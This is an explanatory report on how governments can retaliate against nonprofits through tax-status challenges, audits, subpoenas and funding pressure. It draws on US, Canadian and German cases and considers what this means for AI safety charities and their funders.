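# Government Retaliation Against Nonprofits and the Exposure of AI Safety Philanthropy

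## What government retaliation is and where nonprofits are exposed to it

Government retaliation against a nonprofit is an adverse act, such as an audit, a subpoena or the withdrawal of its tax status, that officials take because of what the organisation says or whom it supports. Officials rarely give that reason and instead cite tax law, consumer protection, foreign influence or terrorism, sometimes with good grounds. For nonprofits that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), the practical questions are what a government could do if it wanted to weaken them and how well they would withstand it.

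AI safety nonprofits do research, policy work or advocacy to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, and they rely largely on donations from a few big funders. Their speech can put them at odds with companies and officials. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, published a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. The Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed it, as did older organizations such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. The signatories wanted government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits of AI models and for states to remain free to go further than Congress. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects such a letter, but how much a signatory could still lose by signing depends partly on its legal form.

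### Legal forms and what each needs from the state

An American nonprofit usually incorporates under state law and gets its income tax exemption from the federal government. An organisation can be incorporated without being tax-exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a guide for members of Congress.

Most research and education groups choose to be 501(c)(3) charities, which pay no income tax and whose donors may deduct their gifts. A charity generally has to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for this status. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, it must work exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, pass none of its earnings to private individuals, keep lobbying below a "substantial part" of its activities and stay out of election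 campaigns. "Substantial" has no fixed meaning. Courts have tolerated lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most charities do not choose the numerical limit that the tax code offers as an alternative. A charity that often writes to Congress about AI bills therefore depends on how IRS officials interpret "substantial". Each year, a charity also files a public Form 990 with its income, spending and officers. It reports the names of its large donors to the IRS on a separate schedule, which it generally need not publish.

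The IRS classes every 501(c)(3) organisation as a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. A foundation typically gets its money from one family or company and gives it away in grants. Because so few people control each foundation, Congress imposes penalty taxes on those that pay out too little, invest recklessly, own too much of a business or fail to supervise certain grants. Foundations also owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying.

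Advocacy groups often prefer section 501(c)(4) status, which lets them lobby without limit and do some campaign work, though their donors generally get no tax deduction. These groups need only notify the IRS within 60 days of forming. Many organisations run a charity alongside a 501(c)(4), which is allowed as long as the charity's resources do not pay for campaigning that the charity itself may not do.

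A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. Donors take a tax deduction when they pay in and recommend grants later, often without the recipient learning their names. The Council on Foundations (2026), an association of grantmakers, explains that the money legally belongs to the sponsor once it is paid in, and that the donor keeps only the right to advise.

A new research project without its own tax status can work under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives gifts for the project, houses it legally and keeps control of the money. The project avoids having to apply to the IRS, but it and everything else the sponsor houses then depend on the sponsor's good standing. In July 2026 a U.S. House committee advanced a bill that would require sponsors to report each sponsorship and would tax at 20% any money they pass along without exercising control, according to EY's *House Ways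 and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026).

Britain splits the IRS's role between a charity regulator and the tax authority. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission registers and supervises charities, while HM Revenue and Customs grants tax reliefs such as Gift Aid, which lets a charity reclaim basic-rate tax on donations. A registered charity may campaign for a change in the law that furthers its purposes, but it may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. Once the Commission opens a statutory inquiry into a charity, it can suspend trustees and restrict the charity's transactions.

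### Retaliation and ordinary enforcement

The state has good reason to enforce most of these rules. Charities do sometimes lobby more than the law allows or enrich their insiders, and an agency that audits a charity on that suspicion is enforcing the law, even if the charity is a loud critic of the government. An audit is retaliation when officials choose the charity because of its views or the causes it supports. This can be true even if the audit finds a real breach, because officials may have looked for breaches only among their critics.

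Suppose a charity publishes a report attacking the President's AI policy, and the IRS then audits the charity and finds that it lobbied more than the law allows. The audit is ordinary enforcement if a computer selected every return with lobbying above a certain share of spending, but it is retaliation if an official added the charity to the list because of the report. The letters, questions and finding are the same in both cases.

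A bipartisan Senate report found that, under President Obama, the IRS singled out applications for tax exemption from Tea Party groups, and from some left-leaning ones, based on their names and policy positions. The agency apologised and settled with some of the groups. *Evolving Threats to the Tax-Exempt Status of 501(c)(3) Nonprofits* (2025), a briefing from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), treats the episode as a sign that both parties have reason to fear selective enforcement.

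An American organisation that believes it is a target of government retaliation can sue under the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment* (2025) explains that it must show that it engaged in protected speech, that an official took an adverse action against it, and that the speech motivated the official. A think tank's report or an open letter will nearly always count as protected speech. The adverse action must be serious enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, under the test both sides accepted in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Prosecutions and dismissals from public jobs plainly qualify, but a frown from a supervisor does not. The Supreme Court has also held that a college board's formal censure of one of its own members did not qualify.

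The hardest part is usually proving that the speech caused the retaliation. The organisation must produce evidence that its speech was a motivating factor, which the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Particular Rights First Amendment Citizen Plaintiff*, defines as "a significant factor, though not necessarily the only factor". The burden then shifts to the official, who wins by showing that he or she would more likely than not have done the same thing anyway. A valid legal ground helps the official at both stages, first as an innocent explanation and then as a defence. Judges also presume that agencies act in good faith. If the complaint is about a prosecution, the organisation must also prove that there was no probable cause, so its claim can fail even if the case was brought out of spite.

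The Media Matters case gives an idea of how much evidence a retaliation claim needs and how differently judges can read that evidence. Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, appeared beside antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, sent the group a sixteen-page demand for records. A lower court blocked the demand, and two of three appeal judges refused to lift the block. They pointed to two years of lawsuits and state inquiries against the group since the article, and to the breadth of the demand, which covered editorial methods and at first lacked the explanation that the statute requires. They also relied on Andrew Ferguson's promises, made before he became FTC chairman, to take on "the radical left" and investigate advertiser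 boycotts, and on his hiring of staff who had publicly disparaged Media Matters.

The D.C. Circuit judges thought those facts close to unprecedented, but still warned that Media Matters faced "a number of daunting legal hurdles" before it could win outright. Judge Walker, in dissent, saw an ordinary antitrust investigation of collusion among advertisers. The FTC had sent seventeen such demands. The article was a year and a half old and did not mention the agency, and no decision-maker there had, on the record, said anything about Media Matters before the investigation began. Few organisations will have as much evidence of retaliation as Media Matters did. If officials say nothing in public and cite a plausible rule, their target will have little evidence beyond suspicious timing.

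Winning in court also brings limited relief. Since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, victims of First Amendment retaliation cannot recover damages from federal officials and may be able to get only a court order to stop the retaliation. State and local officials can still be liable for damages, but immunity often defeats these claims.

### Following a grant from donor to researcher

The easiest way to see where officials can interfere is to follow a single grant. Suppose the founder of a software company puts money into a donor-advised fund and recommends a grant to a small team that studies deception in AI models. The team is not itself a charity, so the money goes to an American fiscal sponsor, which pays researchers in Boston and London.

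The government can retaliate against a founder's company before any gift reaches a charity. The company may need a government contract, an export licence or approval for a merger, and an official with power over one of these can use it to punish the founder for the gift without acting against the nonprofit. Private businesses have already complained of retaliation. In 2025, law firms brought claims over executive orders that President Trump had aimed at particular firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

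Tax status is the weak point for both donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors. A charity that loses its exemption owes income tax and can no longer offer donors a deduction. But a grant from a donor-advised fund may stop without any action by the IRS, because donors can only advise on grants and the fund's sponsor makes the final decision. In spring 2026 federal prosecutors indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group, alleging that it had funnelled over $3 million of donated money to extremist organisations, according to the Council on Foundations' *Community Foundation Public Policy Update* (2026). The group pleaded not guilty, as Financial Planning's *SPLC controversy underscores key limitation of donor-advised funds* reported, but the three largest sponsors of donor-advised funds still suspended grants to it. TaxProf Blog's *DAF Sponsors Should Stand Up for Nonprofit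 Sector Independence* (2026), which quotes three New York University scholars who object to the decision, reports that Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 cited the government's investigation, while Vanguard Charitable cited a rule against grants to any organisation under indictment.

Both charities also hold records that officials may want, such as emails, budgets and donors' names. In the dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Warren Paxton, Jr* (2025), the Texas attorney general demanded, among other things, the sources of Media Matters' funding for its work on X. Such a demand can do harm even before a charity complies, because donors who value their privacy may stop giving. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this in April 2026, in a case about a New Jersey subpoena to a religious group that counsels pregnant women. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026),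 in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, advise clients of the law firm Jenner & Block that the recipient of such a subpoena can sue without waiting for a court to enforce it.

The money then passes through a bank. If the Treasury designates an organisation as a supporter of terrorism, it blocks the organisation's assets, and the organisation automatically loses its tax exemption without a separate IRS review. ICNL counted nine organisations that had lost their exemption this way by April 2025. A bank may also close an account based on its own judgement of the risk.

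The London researchers' share then crosses a border, so two governments can set conditions on it. Some countries require recipients of foreign money to register or seek permission. In the United States, Congress has lately taken more interest in money coming in from abroad. According to EY, bills that the same House committee advanced in July 2026 would require many nonprofits to report gifts from foreign nationals.

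Finally, researchers are exposed because those from abroad need visas and some American graduates rely on a federal programme that forgives the student loans of people in public service work. In March 2025 Trump issued an order that excludes employees of organisations with a "substantial illegal purpose" from the programme. The order's examples include supporting terrorism and aiding breaches of immigration law, and ICNL fears that officials could interpret them broadly enough to cover lawful work.

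The founder's grant contains no public money, but a charity that also takes federal grants gives officials another way to pressure it. The American Bar Association, the main association of US lawyers, won a preliminary injunction against the Justice Department in a dispute over such grants. The judge found, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that the department had probably retaliated unconstitutionally.

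### Threats, inquiries and sanctions

Accounts of pressure on nonprofits often don't distinguish between threats, inquiries and sanctions. A threat is a statement that the government may act, and it starts no legal process. An inquiry begins when an agency opens an audit, demands records or brings a charge that no court has yet decided. The organisation must respond and pay lawyers, but nobody has found it at fault. A sanction is a completed act that takes something away, such as a revoked exemption, a cancelled grant, a blocked account or a conviction.

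Harvard University faced both a threat and a sanction in April 2025. The Intercept's *Trump Doesn’t Need an Executive Order to Kill Progressive Nonprofits* reported that Trump spoke of ending the university's tax exemption, which stayed in place, while the administration cut billions of dollars from its research funding. In May 2026 the White House budget office asked federal agencies for data on their spending on 49 nonprofits, including several foundations, according to the Council on Foundations. This case is harder to classify, but it best fits as an inquiry at its earliest stage, because officials had begun to gather information but had not imposed a sanction.

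An inquiry can do lasting harm without ending in a sanction. The FTC settled with Media Matters in May 2026. According to Media Matters (2026), the agency withdrew its demand, promised never to issue a similar one and confirmed in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. Before the settlement, the group had told the court that some partners had broken off contact, that it had trouble keeping staff and that it had refrained from reporting on the FTC's treatment of an advertising merger. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or lawful giving for fear of punishment.

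Threats may also discourage giving, though the evidence is weaker. Nonprofit leaders told The Intercept in April 2025 that large donors were delaying or refusing grants after officials' remarks about tax status, even though the White House said it was drafting no orders against nonprofits. These are the impressions of fundraisers and grantmakers in one difficult season, and they don't establish how much of the shortage came from fear. Federal cuts had also sent more groups looking for the same private money, and one fund received about 180 proposals in a month, compared with 70 to 100 the year before.

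## Challenges to tax-exempt status

Officials can quickly threaten a charity's tax exemption, but the IRS usually needs many months, and often years, to revoke it. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026), a newsletter article written to reassure worried charities, lists three stages that a revocation has to get through: an examination, an independent appeal and a federal court.

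### How the IRS revokes an exemption

The IRS first has to select the charity for examination. Its computers search annual returns for warning signs, and its staff run projects on particular kinds of organisation. Anyone can also send in a complaint, including a rival group or a member of Congress. *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in June 2026 IRS officials were using whistleblowers to improve compliance among exempt groups and businesses. Agency staff then decide which cases to examine. IRS procedures require them to choose impartially and consistently, with an independent review, as Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock point out in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Selection is the most important stage for a charity that suspects retaliation, but the charity will usually have less evidence about it than about any later stage,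 because outsiders cannot observe it.

The examination begins with a letter in which the agent names the tax years under review and requests documents such as minutes, grant agreements, payroll records and emails. Agents may interview staff and visit the office, and they can issue a summons if the charity refuses to cooperate. Many examinations end with no change, written advice or a penalty tax. The agent may also offer a closing agreement that lets the charity keep its exemption in return for a payment or a change in its conduct.

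If the agent considers the breach too serious for that, he or she sends the charity a report that sets out the facts and the law and proposes revocation. The charity has 30 days to protest to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, whose officers took no part in the examination and can settle the case. The exemption stays in force until the IRS issues a final letter. The IRS can then backdate the revocation to the year the violation began, so the charity may owe several years of back taxes at once.

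After the IRS's final letter, the charity has 90 days to sue in the US Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It must prove that the IRS's grounds are wrong. While the case is pending, an individual donor can still deduct gifts of up to $1,000 in total. This helps a charity with thousands of small donors but is almost no help to one that depends on a few large gifts.

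A charity usually cannot sue to prevent the IRS from revoking its tax-exempt status, because the Anti-Injunction Act bars most suits that would restrain the collection of tax. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that the Act barred such a suit by Bob Jones University, a Christian college in South Carolina. Courts have since allowed a narrow exception. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit let Z Street, a pro-Israel group, sue the IRS for allegedly delaying its application for tax-exempt status because of its views. The court reasoned that the group was challenging the delay and not a tax.

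A charity that fails to file its annual return for three years in a row loses its exemption automatically, without going through these stages.

### The grounds for revocation

Excess lobbying is probably the ground that an AI policy charity has most reason to worry about, because "substantial" is so vague. The numerical test, which most charities decline to use, is more generous than it looks. It lets a charity devote to lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $5 million budget could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying. It would owe a 25% tax on anything above that, and would lose its exemption only if it normally exceeded the limit by more than half over four years. Under the vague test, a single year of excess lobbying may be enough to lose the exemption. In June 1966,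 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, bought newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. The IRS warned almost immediately that gifts to the club might no longer be deductible, and later revoked its charitable status.

The ban on campaigning for or against candidates has no such threshold. In 1992 Branch Ministries, a church in New York State, bought full-page newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton, and the IRS revoked its exemption. The church argued that the agency had ignored other churches' campaigning, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in 2000 because the church could not name another church that had done the same thing and kept its exemption.

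A charity can also lose its status by serving private interests, even if no insider takes any money. In 1989 the Tax Court held that a school for campaign workers did not qualify, because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. An AI research charity could face a similar argument if most of its output served a single company.

An illegal purpose can also disqualify an organisation from tax exemption. In the 1970s the IRS refused an exemption to an anti-war group that urged demonstrators to commit civil disobedience. If an organisation's purpose is lawful but some of its activities are not, the IRS weighs how much of its effort goes into breaking the law and how serious the offences are. ICNL quotes an IRS illustration that a great many breaches of local pollution rules might be needed to disqualify a charity, but a charity that devoted 0.01% of its activities to robbing banks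 would not be exempt.

The broadest ground for challenging a charity's exemption is that its purpose is contrary to "fundamental public policy". The Supreme Court accepted this ground in 1983, when it upheld the revocation of Bob Jones University's exemption because the university banned interracial dating. No federal law then forbade the ban, but the Court pointed to decades of court rulings, statutes and executive orders against racial discrimination in education. It said officials should use the doctrine only where there can be "no doubt" about the policy. According to ICNL, the IRS has since used the doctrine almost exclusively against racial discrimination in education, and courts have not extended it.

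Some politicians and campaigners want the IRS to revoke certain nonprofits' tax-exempt status. In 2024, sixteen senators asked the agency to consider doing so for three groups involved in pro-Palestinian protests, although they accepted that the groups' conduct might be legal. In April 2025, an activist group complained to the IRS about three foundations with scholarships or grants for racial minorities. One of them, the Gates Foundation, opened its programme to all races before the IRS acted. The IRS itself has proposed a rule under which as many as 18,000 private schools could lose their exemptions over race-based diversity policies, according to Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*.

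The proposed rule concerns schools and race, so it stays close to the facts of *Bob Jones*. To use the doctrine against an AI safety group, the IRS would have to show that the group's purpose violates a settled policy shared by all three branches of government. A president's preference for faster AI development would fall far short of that standard.

### The ban on ordering audits

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress passed it in 1998, mindful of President Nixon's attempts to use the agency against his political enemies. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog. The penalty for a wilful breach is a fine, up to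 five years in prison or both.

The law has several gaps. It does not cover the attorney general, members of Congress or Treasury officials below the secretary, unless they are passing on a request from someone it does cover. It applies only to requests about a "particular taxpayer", so a president who orders the IRS to look harder at a whole category of organisations, without naming any, has a good argument that the ban does not apply. The Treasury secretary may make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy. Because the ban is a criminal law, enforcement depends on a watchdog and prosecutors in the same executive branch as the officials they would investigate.

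In July 2026 the IRS lost its top lawyer, by some accounts because of a dispute over the ban. Kenneth Kies, the acting chief counsel, had once been President Trump's tax lawyer. Bloomberg first reported his departure, and the Wall Street Journal the conflict behind it. Three people familiar with the matter told Bogage of Reuters that Kies had refused White House demands to take part in audits and had cited the ban (*Top US tax lawyer forced out after White House clash*, 2026). Two administration officials blamed his temperament instead, and his opponents had other reasons to want him gone, including disagreements over tax breaks for landowners.

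More than a dozen Democratic senators asked the watchdog to investigate. The White House replied that Kies was not a team player, according to Hussein's *Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report adds that it is unclear which audits were at issue, and nothing so far connects the audits to nonprofits. If the three sources are right, though, the ban worked as Congress intended while Kies was there, but the officials who wanted the audits then got a chance to choose his successor.

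### What revocation costs

The clearest loss is the donor's tax deduction. Suppose a donor with $10 million of income makes a single cash gift of $1 million during the year. Through 2025, the whole gift was deductible at the top tax rate of 37%. Under the 2025 tax law, starting in 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, so this donor can't deduct the first $50,000. The deduction also saves top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar deducted.

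| A $1 million cash gift | Exempt charity, 2025 | Exempt charity, 2026 | After revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible amount | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $0 |
| Federal tax saved | $370,000 | $332,500 | $0 |
| After-tax cost to the donor | $630,000 | $667,500 | $1,000,000 |

Revocation in 2026 thus raises the after-tax cost of a $1 million gift by about half. A donor willing to give up only $667,500 after tax will give that amount instead of $1 million, and the organisation loses a third of its income from that donor. Very rich donors may also owe federal gift tax, because gifts to charities are exempt but gifts to a taxable nonprofit may not be. Someone who has used up the $15 million lifetime allowance could owe 40% of the gift. Donors can generally rely on the IRS's public list of charities when deducting gifts until the agency announces the revocation, unless they knew about the problem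 or helped cause it.

An organisation that loses its exemption becomes a taxable corporation and pays 21% federal tax on its profits. Gifts are not taxable income, even for an ordinary company, so the tax falls mainly on investment returns, fees and contract work, although the IRS may dispute whether a grant with many conditions is really a gift. A group with $20 million in reserves that earn 5% a year would owe up to $210,000 on those earnings. It would probably also lose state exemptions from property and sales tax, and its staff could no longer count their jobs there towards student loan forgiveness as charity employees. The tax code also bars a charity that loses its status for lobbying or campaigning from becoming a 501(c)(4).

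The deduction matters less for groups that rely on foundations, because the founder took it when giving money to the foundation, and the recipient's status does not change it. A foundation may also legally fund an organisation that has no exemption if the grant is for a charitable purpose and the foundation supervises it, which tax lawyers call "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must look into the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement that bars using the money for lobbying or campaigning, and report the grant to the IRS. The recipient must keep the grant separate from its other funds and report how it spends the money.

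A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20% of the grant, and 100% if it does not correct the failure. Sponsors of donor-advised funds can also make supervised grants. The work and bad publicity may deter many funders that could lawfully continue. A research group might survive on supervised grants, but an advocacy group would struggle because it could not spend the money on lobbying.

The tax code is much harsher on foundations that break the rules themselves. If the violations are wilful and repeated, or flagrant, the IRS can end the organisation's status as a foundation and demand back every tax benefit that it and its main donors received from that status, up to the value of the foundation's assets. For an organisation with a single large funder, an attack on the funder's status would therefore be more dangerous than an attack on its own.

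### Earlier campaigns in the United States, Canada and Germany

American politicians have targeted foundations through general legislation as well as individual audits. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation, then the country's largest, paid for voter registration in Cleveland before the city elected Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a major American city. It also backed a bitterly contested experiment in community control of New York schools and gave study grants to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. Congressmen attacked these grants at hearings in 1969, and the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, defended them in a manner many found arrogant.

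Congress then passed the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which put a 4% tax on foundations' investment income, banned them from lobbying and self-dealing, restricted their funding of voter registration and made them supervise grants to organisations without charitable status. A Senate committee also voted to limit the life of foundations to 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the idea. Congress was also responding to abuses unrelated to Ford that the Treasury had documented in 1965, including families who used foundations to keep control of their companies and avoid tax. The law therefore combined reform with anger at Ford's politics. Ford kept its tax exemption, but every foundation has been subject to the law since, whatever its views.

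In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on foundations' investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10% for those with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate dropped the increase. The increase would have applied to large foundations of every political leaning, so a court would have found it very hard to call it retaliation against any one of them.

The Tea Party affair shows that the IRS can harm nonprofits without revoking their exemptions. From 2010, staff in its Cincinnati office set aside applications for exemption that contained terms such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". Most came from groups seeking 501(c)(4) status. In 2013 the agency's watchdog reviewed 296 applications that staff had treated as potentially political. By the end of 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of them and rejected none, while applicants had withdrawn 28. The other 160 were still open, some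 after more than three years and two election seasons. The IRS had also sent groups unnecessary and intrusive questions, and asked some for the names of their donors.

The two parties never agreed on whether political bias explained this. Staff had to decide whether each group was too political for its exemption, and later reviews found that they had also used left-wing search terms. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2015 after finding poor management but no crime. No evidence emerged that the White House had ordered the scrutiny, so section 7217 would have made no difference. A delay like this might harm a new AI safety organisation more than an audit would harm an established one, because many funders will not give to a group that is still waiting for tax-exempt status.

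Canada's case is better documented as a deliberate audit campaign. In January 2012 Joe Oliver, the natural resources minister in Stephen Harper's Conservative government, accused "environmental and other radical groups" of using foreign money to obstruct pipelines. Two months later, the budget gave the Canada Revenue Agency C$8 million, later raised to C$13.4 million, to check charities' political activities. At the time, Canadian charities could spend up to 10% of their resources on non-partisan political work. The agency planned 60 audits, including several of well-known environmental groups, and insisted that ministers had no say in whom it chose. Critics at the left-leaning Broadbent Institute replied that several conservative charities had reported no political activity, despite their obvious interest in policy, and seemed to have escaped audits.

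A new Liberal government wound up the programme in January 2016, cancelled the last six audits, and reported that charities had largely followed the rules. Five of the 30 audits finished by then had led to a decision to revoke a charity's registration, mainly for reasons other than politics. The programme's budget was C$13.4 million for 54 audits, or roughly C$250,000 each, not including what the charities spent on lawyers and staff time.

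The evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from charities' own accounts. Gareth Kirkby, a graduate student at Royal Roads University, interviewed charity leaders for a 2014 thesis, and they described softening their public statements and avoiding some subjects. The sample was too small to estimate how common this was. But people who censor themselves have little reason to exaggerate it in confidential interviews, and their accounts are consistent with what Media Matters later told an American court.

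Auditors concluded that almost all the work of one charity, Canada Without Poverty, was political, because it tried to reduce poverty by changing policy. The charity challenged the 10% limit in court, and in July 2018 an Ontario court struck it down as a breach of freedom of expression. Parliament abolished the limit that December, and Canadian charities may now do unlimited non-partisan policy work that furthers their purposes. Charities ended up with more freedom than they had before the campaign, but it took six years, a change of government and a charity willing to go to court.

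German law moved in the opposite direction. In 2014 the Frankfurt tax office withdrew charitable status from Attac, a network that campaigns against what it sees as the harms of globalisation. A lower court sided with Attac, but the Federal Fiscal Court overturned that decision in January 2019. It ruled that Attac's campaigns, for example for a tax on financial transactions, did not count as "political education". The court reasoned that education has to be open-minded and that a charity may not use it as a cover for pushing its own demands on politicians and the public. General political campaigning is not among the charitable purposes listed in German tax law. Later in 2019 Campact, a large online campaigning group, also lost its charitable status. Attac lost its remaining appeals in the tax courts and took the case to the Constitutional Court.

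The judges in the Attac case gave a reasoned reading of the statute, and nobody had to show that officials disliked the group's views. Their ruling still harmed campaigning groups much more widely than Canada's audits did, because a ruling on what counts as charitable applies to every organisation with a similar purpose. A group that describes its work as education but spends most of its time pressing for one policy would be vulnerable to the same reasoning.

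### The bill against "terrorist supporting" groups

Supporting terrorism is already a crime in the United States, and the government can suspend a designated terrorist group's tax exemption. H.R. 9495, which the House passed by 219 votes to 184 in November 2024, would have added a quicker way to revoke exemptions. The Treasury secretary could have labelled a nonprofit a "terrorist supporting organization" for giving material support to a designated terrorist group in the previous three years. The nonprofit would have had 90 days to show that it had not given the support, or to try to recover the money. Otherwise it would have lost its exemption, and could then have appealed to the IRS appeals office or a federal court. The Treasury could have withheld some of its evidence on national security grounds.

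The bill's supporters wanted to stop tax-favoured money from reaching groups such as Hamas after its attack on Israel in October 2023. An earlier version had passed the House in April 2024 with only 11 votes against. The later version also gave tax relief to Americans held hostage abroad, which nobody opposed. Most Democrats turned against the bill after Trump won the presidential election that November. According to ICNL, the main criticisms were that existing law already covered such funding, that the criteria gave Treasury officials too much discretion, and that charities could face a stricter standard than businesses that had done the same thing.

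The Senate never passed either version. House Republicans added similar language to a draft of their large tax bill in May 2025 but removed it before the House voted. The provision would have let a single cabinet member impose the penalty before the charity had to prove its innocence. It would matter to AI safety groups mainly as a precedent, since few of them send money to places in or near conflict zones.

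### What the Treasury and the IRS have done since 2025

The present campaign has relied mostly on existing law. In September 2025 Trump signed NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on political violence, which told the IRS to refer to the Justice Department organisations suspected of funding such violence. By November nonprofits were double-checking how they monitored grants and strengthening their ties with Congress, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nervous Nonprofits Brace for Trump-Driven Criminal Tax Scrutiny* (2025). In December Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered law enforcement agencies to map the financial backers of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and to pursue tax crimes where applicable. Nonprofit Brief reports that in January 2026 every Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to take "a more hands-on approach" to nonprofits and to revoke exemptions where necessary.

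The most specific account of a plan to revoke exemptions is a New York Post report of 27 August 2026. It said Treasury officials were reviewing the tax status of the Open Society Foundations, founded by the financier George Soros, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and various "anti-corporate" and labour-aligned groups. Members of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "inner circle" were reportedly drafting a "blueprint" for revocations and hoped to finish "a good chunk" before the midterm elections in November. The report also raised the possibility of large back payments and penalties. Alaska Native News' *Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us* (2026) notes that the Post relied on three unnamed sources. The Post is a conservative paper with little reason to invent a story that embarrasses the administration, but its report describes an intention, and such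 plans often change or collapse.

Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and Warnock opened an inquiry within a week. In a letter to Bessent and Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, they asked for the blueprint and the names of the officials behind it. They also asked whether anyone had tried to speed up cases before the elections, and whether Bessent was relying on the tax-policy exception in section 7217. They added that Treasury officials who looked at individual tax files might have broken a separate law on taxpayer privacy. Earlier in the year, Bisignano had told the committee that the president's attacks on his opponents had "no influence" on the IRS.

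The senators were in the minority and could not force an answer. The next day, two House Democrats introduced the PROOF Act, which would write into law procedural protections for nonprofits under examination.

Stronger evidence of action came on 17 November, when the New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo it had obtained. The agency had opened at least four criminal investigations into left-wing organisations, according to Walker's *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), a summary of the Times report by the left-wing outlet Truthout. IRS staff had also worked with the FBI on protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, looking at protesters' records on the payment app Venmo and at organisations the administration believed were funding the demonstrations. The memo did not name the groups under investigation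 or explain why the agency had opened the cases.

Without the reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether the four cases rest on evidence of tax crimes or on the groups' politics. The memo shows that the campaign has moved beyond threats to inquiries. Criminal inquiries are harder on a charity than ordinary examinations because agents can gather evidence for a long time before the target learns of the case, and the IRS appeals office cannot stop a prosecution. The Post described plans and the Times described investigations, but neither reported a completed revocation.

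### Policing a subsidy

The government's case rests on a principle that courts have accepted for decades: a tax exemption costs the Treasury money, and a deduction makes other taxpayers pay part of the donor's gift. In 1983 the Supreme Court described both as a form of subsidy and held that Congress did not have to subsidise lobbying. On this view, the IRS has a duty to check that charities earn their privileges. Democrats have called for such checks too. In 2021 Wyden himself urged the IRS to revoke the exemptions of organisations that had "played a role" in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

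Wyden and Warnock accept much of this. In a letter quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Warnock Probe Political Targeting of Non-Profits By Trump Officials* (2026), they wrote that organisations that break the rules should face enforcement whatever their politics, but that none should face scrutiny because officials "disapprove of their views". The Supreme Court similarly warned in its subsidy ruling that the result might differ if Congress used subsidies to suppress ideas. The dispute is therefore about how officials choose their targets, since a subsidy gives them a reason to audit charities in general but not to start with the president's critics.

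Two recent developments make the choice of targets look less neutral. In September 2026 the Justice Department told an appeals court it largely agreed with religious groups challenging the limits on churches' political activity, according to Bloomberg News' *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). The department's position may be sincere, because churches have religious freedom arguments that other charities lack. But the administration sought looser rules for one set of charities in the same month that senators questioned it about a crackdown on another.

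The IRS also lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (2026) by Williamson and Chen, who track the agency for the Brookings Institution and argue that politics increasingly shapes its work. Bisignano maintains that it has enough staff. A smaller agency will probably examine fewer charities, which lowers the risk for most of them. But it also leaves more room for favouritism, because officials who can pursue only a few cases have to pass over many others with similar faults. To show favouritism, a charity they did pursue would need to find one they passed over that had the same conduct but different politics, and the tax files that could identify it are confidential.

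## Foreign-agent and foreign-funding laws

Foreign money gives a government a reason to inspect any nonprofit, not just tax-exempt charities. Many countries ban foreigners from paying for election campaigns. Foreign-agent and foreign-funding laws extend the same concern about foreign influence to groups that publish research, lobby or run clinics. These laws matter to AI safety groups because grants in the field often cross borders.

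The laws differ most in what triggers them. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies to people and groups that act for someone abroad. Several other countries' laws apply to any group that receives foreign money, sometimes only above a threshold. Some laws let an official decide whom they cover, and the official may need no evidence of foreign money or foreign direction. The consequences can include an entry in a public register, labels, spending caps, permit requirements, taxes and closure.

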